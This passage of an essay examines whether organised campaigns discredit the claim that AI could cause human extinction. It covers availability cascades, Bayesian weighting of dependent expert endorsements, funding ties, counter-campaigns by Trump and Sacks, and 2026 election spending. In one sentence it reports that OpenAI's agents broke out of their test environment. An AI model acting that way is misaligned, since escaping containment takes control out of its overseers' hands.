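If campaigners can move public opinion, people who reject the extinction claim have an easy explanation for why others accept it. Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation, David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, told Fox News that the warning was "a well-orchestrated media op". He said it was meant to scare the public into accepting a government takeover of AI, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump and His Advisor Describe Criticism of AI as a Shadowy Plot*. Critics on the left blamed different people. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, wrote of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic".

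Sacks and Tenbarge disagree about who benefits, but both explain where the fear came from and treat that explanation as a reason not to share the fear. Philosophers call this a debunking argument.

### From "a campaign spread it" to "nothing supports it"

The argument has four steps:

1. People believe the extinction claim because an organised campaign spread it.
2. Campaigns spread false beliefs as well as true ones.
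3. The number of people who believe the claim is therefore weak evidence that it is true.
4. The claim is therefore unsupported.

A campaign is part of the reason the belief spread. But people also tried ChatGPT and read about the attack on Hugging Face, and no poll has separated these influences. Hinton says he changed his mind partly because a language model could explain jokes, which campaigners had nothing to do with.

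Campaigns spread both true and false beliefs. Kuran and Sunstein list McCarthyism, the struggle for black civil rights and the fall of communism among their examples of availability cascades. They say campaigners are less likely to succeed where people have reliable information of their own, which normally gives true claims some advantage. For example, a campaign could not convince drivers for long that petrol was free, because they buy it themselves. Nobody can check the extinction claim from personal experience, so a false warning might spread about as well as a true one, and the warning's popularity is weak evidence that it is true.

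A claim spread by an organised campaign can still be supported, and popularity was never the only evidence for this one. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), the philosopher Maarten Boudry recalls that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public. The tobacco industry later used this history to attack smoking bans elsewhere. But the evidence that smoking causes cancer is overwhelming, so it doesn't matter who first campaigned against smoking.

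Boudry mainly argues, though, that a belief's origins do matter when it has little else to support it. People using a Ouija board see a glass spell out words and conclude that a spirit is moving it. When they learn that their own unconscious movements push the glass, they lose their only reason for believing in the spirit.

The extinction claim falls somewhere between smoking and the Ouija board. Quintin Pope could dispute Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution without considering who had publicised it, and OpenAI's agents did break out of their test environment. But there is no body of evidence about extinction comparable to the medical evidence about smoking. Someone who ignores the publicity still has to assess the arguments and incidents, and may well find them weak.

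Discrediting the source of a claim also does less to refute it than people tend to think. The philosopher Kevin Klement writes that reasoning from a belief's origin is far more likely to succeed in supporting the belief than in undermining it. If a good thermometer reads 20 degrees, that is a reason to think the room is at 20 degrees. If the thermometer turns out to be broken, that reason disappears, but the room may still be at 20 degrees. Likewise, even fully exposing the campaign would not show that AI is safe. Trump overlooked this when he called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax".

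In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky, who has an obvious interest in the question, distinguishes a belief's original cause from its present justification. His example is the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, he argues that someone who can judge an argument directly has less need to know who made it. Most people can't judge the technical arguments about AI, so they rely heavily on who endorses the claim and how many people do.

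### What ten endorsements are worth

Suppose a woman gives the extinction claim a 5 per cent chance of being true. (This is her confidence that AI *could* kill everyone, so it is not a p(doom).) She then hears ten people endorse the claim. Each endorsement, taken alone, is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, tells her what to do:

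$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{ten endorsements}\mid\text{claim true})}{P(\text{ten endorsements}\mid\text{claim false})}$$

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 5 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 19, and doubles the odds for each independent endorsement. If ten people endorse it after judging the matter separately, she doubles the odds ten times and reaches 1,024 to 19, or about 98 per cent. If nine of them repeated the first, she doubles the odds once, to 2 to 19, or about 9.5 per cent. If an organiser would have kept asking people until ten agreed, whether or not the claim was true, the endorsements give her no evidence and she should stay at 5 per cent.

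| How the ten endorsements came about | Multiply the odds by | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate judgements | 1,024 | 98% |
| One judgement, and nine people who each checked it a little | 4.7 | 20% |
| One judgement, repeated by nine people | 2 | 9.5% |
| All ten would have appeared either way | 1 | 5% |

In the 20 per cent case, each of the nine later endorsements is 1.1 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, given what the earlier people said. The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure how much more likely a scientist is to warn of extinction if the danger is real. But the example shows that the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how much each endorsement adds to the earlier ones, which a list of names doesn't show.

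Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used similar reasoning against the idea that a novice should decide by counting the experts on each side. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting is often a bad idea, but argues that an endorsement can add something even when it depends on somebody else's. There is good reason to agree with him. If an engineer has worked with twenty scientists and chooses to trust Hinton, her choice is some evidence about how reliable Hinton is, even if she has done no research on extinction herself.

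Zach Barnett, another philosopher, proposes asking whether one could have expected the agreement beforehand, a test that works well for campaigns. If it was certain that twenty people would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief counts for only as much as one person's. In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, Weatherson (2021) worked through three cases of a person who defers to two experts, and found that the right response depends on how she believes the experts are related.

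### Who reached the view separately?

Three Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly supported Coxon's account. They worked for the same company, could discuss the same internal results, and were all responding to the same resignation, so their agreement is much closer to one endorsement than to three. Their support may still be valuable, because they have worked with models that outsiders have never seen.

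Coxon's own endorsement may have been predictable. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long tried to build AGI, looked into Coxon's past in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He reports that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from two funds of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. A year later Coxon reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the funders of Open Philanthropy. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip", because the records no longer seem to be public. He also notes that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the same movement, has for years advised people to join AI companies and change them from within.

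Goertzel concludes that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" before he entered the industry, though he accepts that the fear seems heartfelt. The grant and the fellowship are weak evidence of what Coxon believed, but the conclusion fits his account of reading *Superintelligence* at school. If Goertzel is right, Coxon's fear did not start with what he found as an engineer inside an AI company. That would not weaken his report that many colleagues shared his fear, because several of them confirmed it.

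The same problem affects the number of worried people inside the companies. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) explains that many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they already believed that AI could do great good or great harm. The companies would therefore employ many worried people even if nothing alarming happened there. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, writes that he finds people from this movement and related ones everywhere, both among AI's developers and among those sounding the alarm. A warning that seems to come from both the industry and its critics may therefore come from people who have read the same books and know one another.

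Shared funders raise a different problem because they can favour people who already hold a certain view, even if they don't change what anyone believes. They can decide who gets money for a research group, a fellowship or a video. The public then hears from funded people who agree with each other, but not from the applicants who were turned down.

Some endorsements are harder to attribute to the campaign. Few could have predicted that Hinton would change his mind in 2023, although his usual figure of 10 to 20 per cent takes account of other people's opinions. Paul Christiano has been part of the AI safety community for years, but his warning in September 2026 went against his own earlier expectations. By Barnett's test, that change should count for more than another warning from someone who has always been worried. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had barely thought about the danger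 gave the same median estimate as everyone else. They probably had not copied the campaigners, but they also knew little about the subject, and the people who know it well have mostly read one another's work.

If the famous endorsements amounted to only three separate judgements, the woman in the example would raise her estimate from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent. She should also count the people who considered the claim and rejected it, because a list of signatories leaves them out. One independent sceptic, whose doubts are twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, cancels out one independent endorsement.

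### Is "availability entrepreneur" a neutral term?

Kuran and Sunstein meant the term to cover good campaigns as well as bad ones, and they say that campaigns often benefit society by overcoming public apathy. But their wording is not neutral, since they call availability entrepreneurs "manipulative salespeople" even when praising them for providing vital services. Few people would describe themselves that way, so the label is mostly useful against opponents, as are cruder labels like "psyop".

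Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, is an exception. In his post *Availability Cascades*, he calls Kuran and Sunstein's article the most important paper he has come across in 20 years. He applies the idea to politicians, professors, charities, journalists and start-up founders, and says his post is an attempt to start an availability cascade about availability cascades. He also rejects the last step of the debunking argument, because he thinks neither the existence nor the size of a cascade shows whether a topic is important.

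Andreessen is right about that, but a label that fits everyone who promotes anything is not very useful. The three tests used for Hinton and the others are stricter because they require evidence of what someone intended. They apply equally to people who campaign against the extinction claim.

### The campaign against the warning

Andreessen himself passes the test. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity as a category error and urged governments to let companies build AI as fast as they can. Sacks passes too. He coined or popularised memorable phrases for the claim that the fear is manufactured, and he wants politicians to reject the regulation it might produce. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the reaction to Coxon was a "psyop" connected with the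 coming elections.

The title of Basu's article comes from Trump, who gave himself that name on 14 September in a series of posts that grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation and climate change as hoaxes. The same day he told a conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over". The Pentagon joined in with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". These can fairly be called availability campaigns, because they link an unfamiliar subject to enemies that supporters already recognise, much as the Center for AI Safety linked AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

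In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) investigated how organised the backlash was. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or political groups funded by the industry. Johnston writes from the AI safety side and admits that it has many well-funded groups, but he thinks the accusation of a paid campaign applies equally to the accusers.

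His evidence has the same weakness as Goertzel's. Both men show that people with similar opinions share connections and donors, but not that anybody gave instructions. One would also expect a spike after a post with over 100 million views if angry people were acting separately. Johnston found some people who were, including critics on the left and others with no known ties to the industry.

#### Money in the 2026 elections

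Super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, have worked on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, which opposes regulation it considers stifling, and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm. Amodei gave $1 million to the rival network, Public First, which favours stronger safeguards. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit, though Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one congressional candidate in New York.

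Most of this spending was about who should regulate AI, so not all of it counts as a campaign about extinction. In Kansas, another AI group ran an advertisement to promote the technology and warn that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, is a clearer case of a campaign about extinction because it is linked to the account "Doomers are dumb".

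*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency committees had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called in the November election. Almost nothing about extinction can be inferred from these results, because voters had many other reasons for their choices and cryptocurrency groups supplied much of the money.

The debunking argument is flawed because it applies to both campaigns. If organised publicity were enough to make a claim unsupported, the belief that AI will *not* kill everyone would also be unsupported, because rich and powerful people promote it too. Gary Marcus, who thinks extinction by 2030 is absurd, disagrees in a better way. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he first corrected false stories about Coxon, including a claim that Coxon was a Democratic operative.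 He then separated what Coxon could know, such as his colleagues' beliefs, from what lay outside his expertise.

### A neglected danger or a distorted agenda?

One argument for campaigning is that people have no past human extinction to remember, so if they judge danger by examples, they will tend to ignore this one until it is too late. Kuran and Sunstein note that cascades can also silence concern about serious dangers, and that this neglect may cause many premature deaths. Companies have strong reasons to publicise the benefits of AI, while the people who would suffer most from a catastrophe include children and future generations, who can't vote or donate. Others have to speak for them, and publishing a technical report without publicity is unlikely to be enough.

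The stakes also justify attention at low probabilities. A one in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people equals, on average, eight million deaths. A government that spent nothing on a danger of that size would be reckless, even though the disaster would probably never happen. On this view, an availability campaign corrects an error that the availability heuristic has already caused.

But the same multiplication is the best reason to worry about distorted priorities. Nobody can measure the probability, and if it is one in a billion instead, the average falls to eight deaths. A campaigner who multiplies a guess by the whole population can make almost any other problem look small. No study could expose a false alarm about extinction the way later research did at Love Canal, because surviving one year doesn't rule out disaster the next. A mistaken campaign could continue for decades as a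 result.

The extinction warning would also compete with problems that people can already observe. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes the same complaint. Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among individual readers, which leaves open whether it happens in legislatures. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to protect governments from this kind of pressure with peer review, cost-benefit analysis and a public website of scientific information about risks. Those safeguards would help less here, because there is no reliable figure for the risk of extinction to publish.

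The case for correcting neglect is stronger when campaigners ask for measures that would be worthwhile even if the extinction claim is false. Outside testing of AI models is one such measure, since it could also catch systems that hack companies or help criminals. The permanent ban on superintelligence that Sanders proposed is much harder to justify that way, because it would mean giving up possible cures for diseases. Its supporters therefore need considerable confidence in the warning, and they can't get it by counting endorsements from people who learned of the danger from one another.
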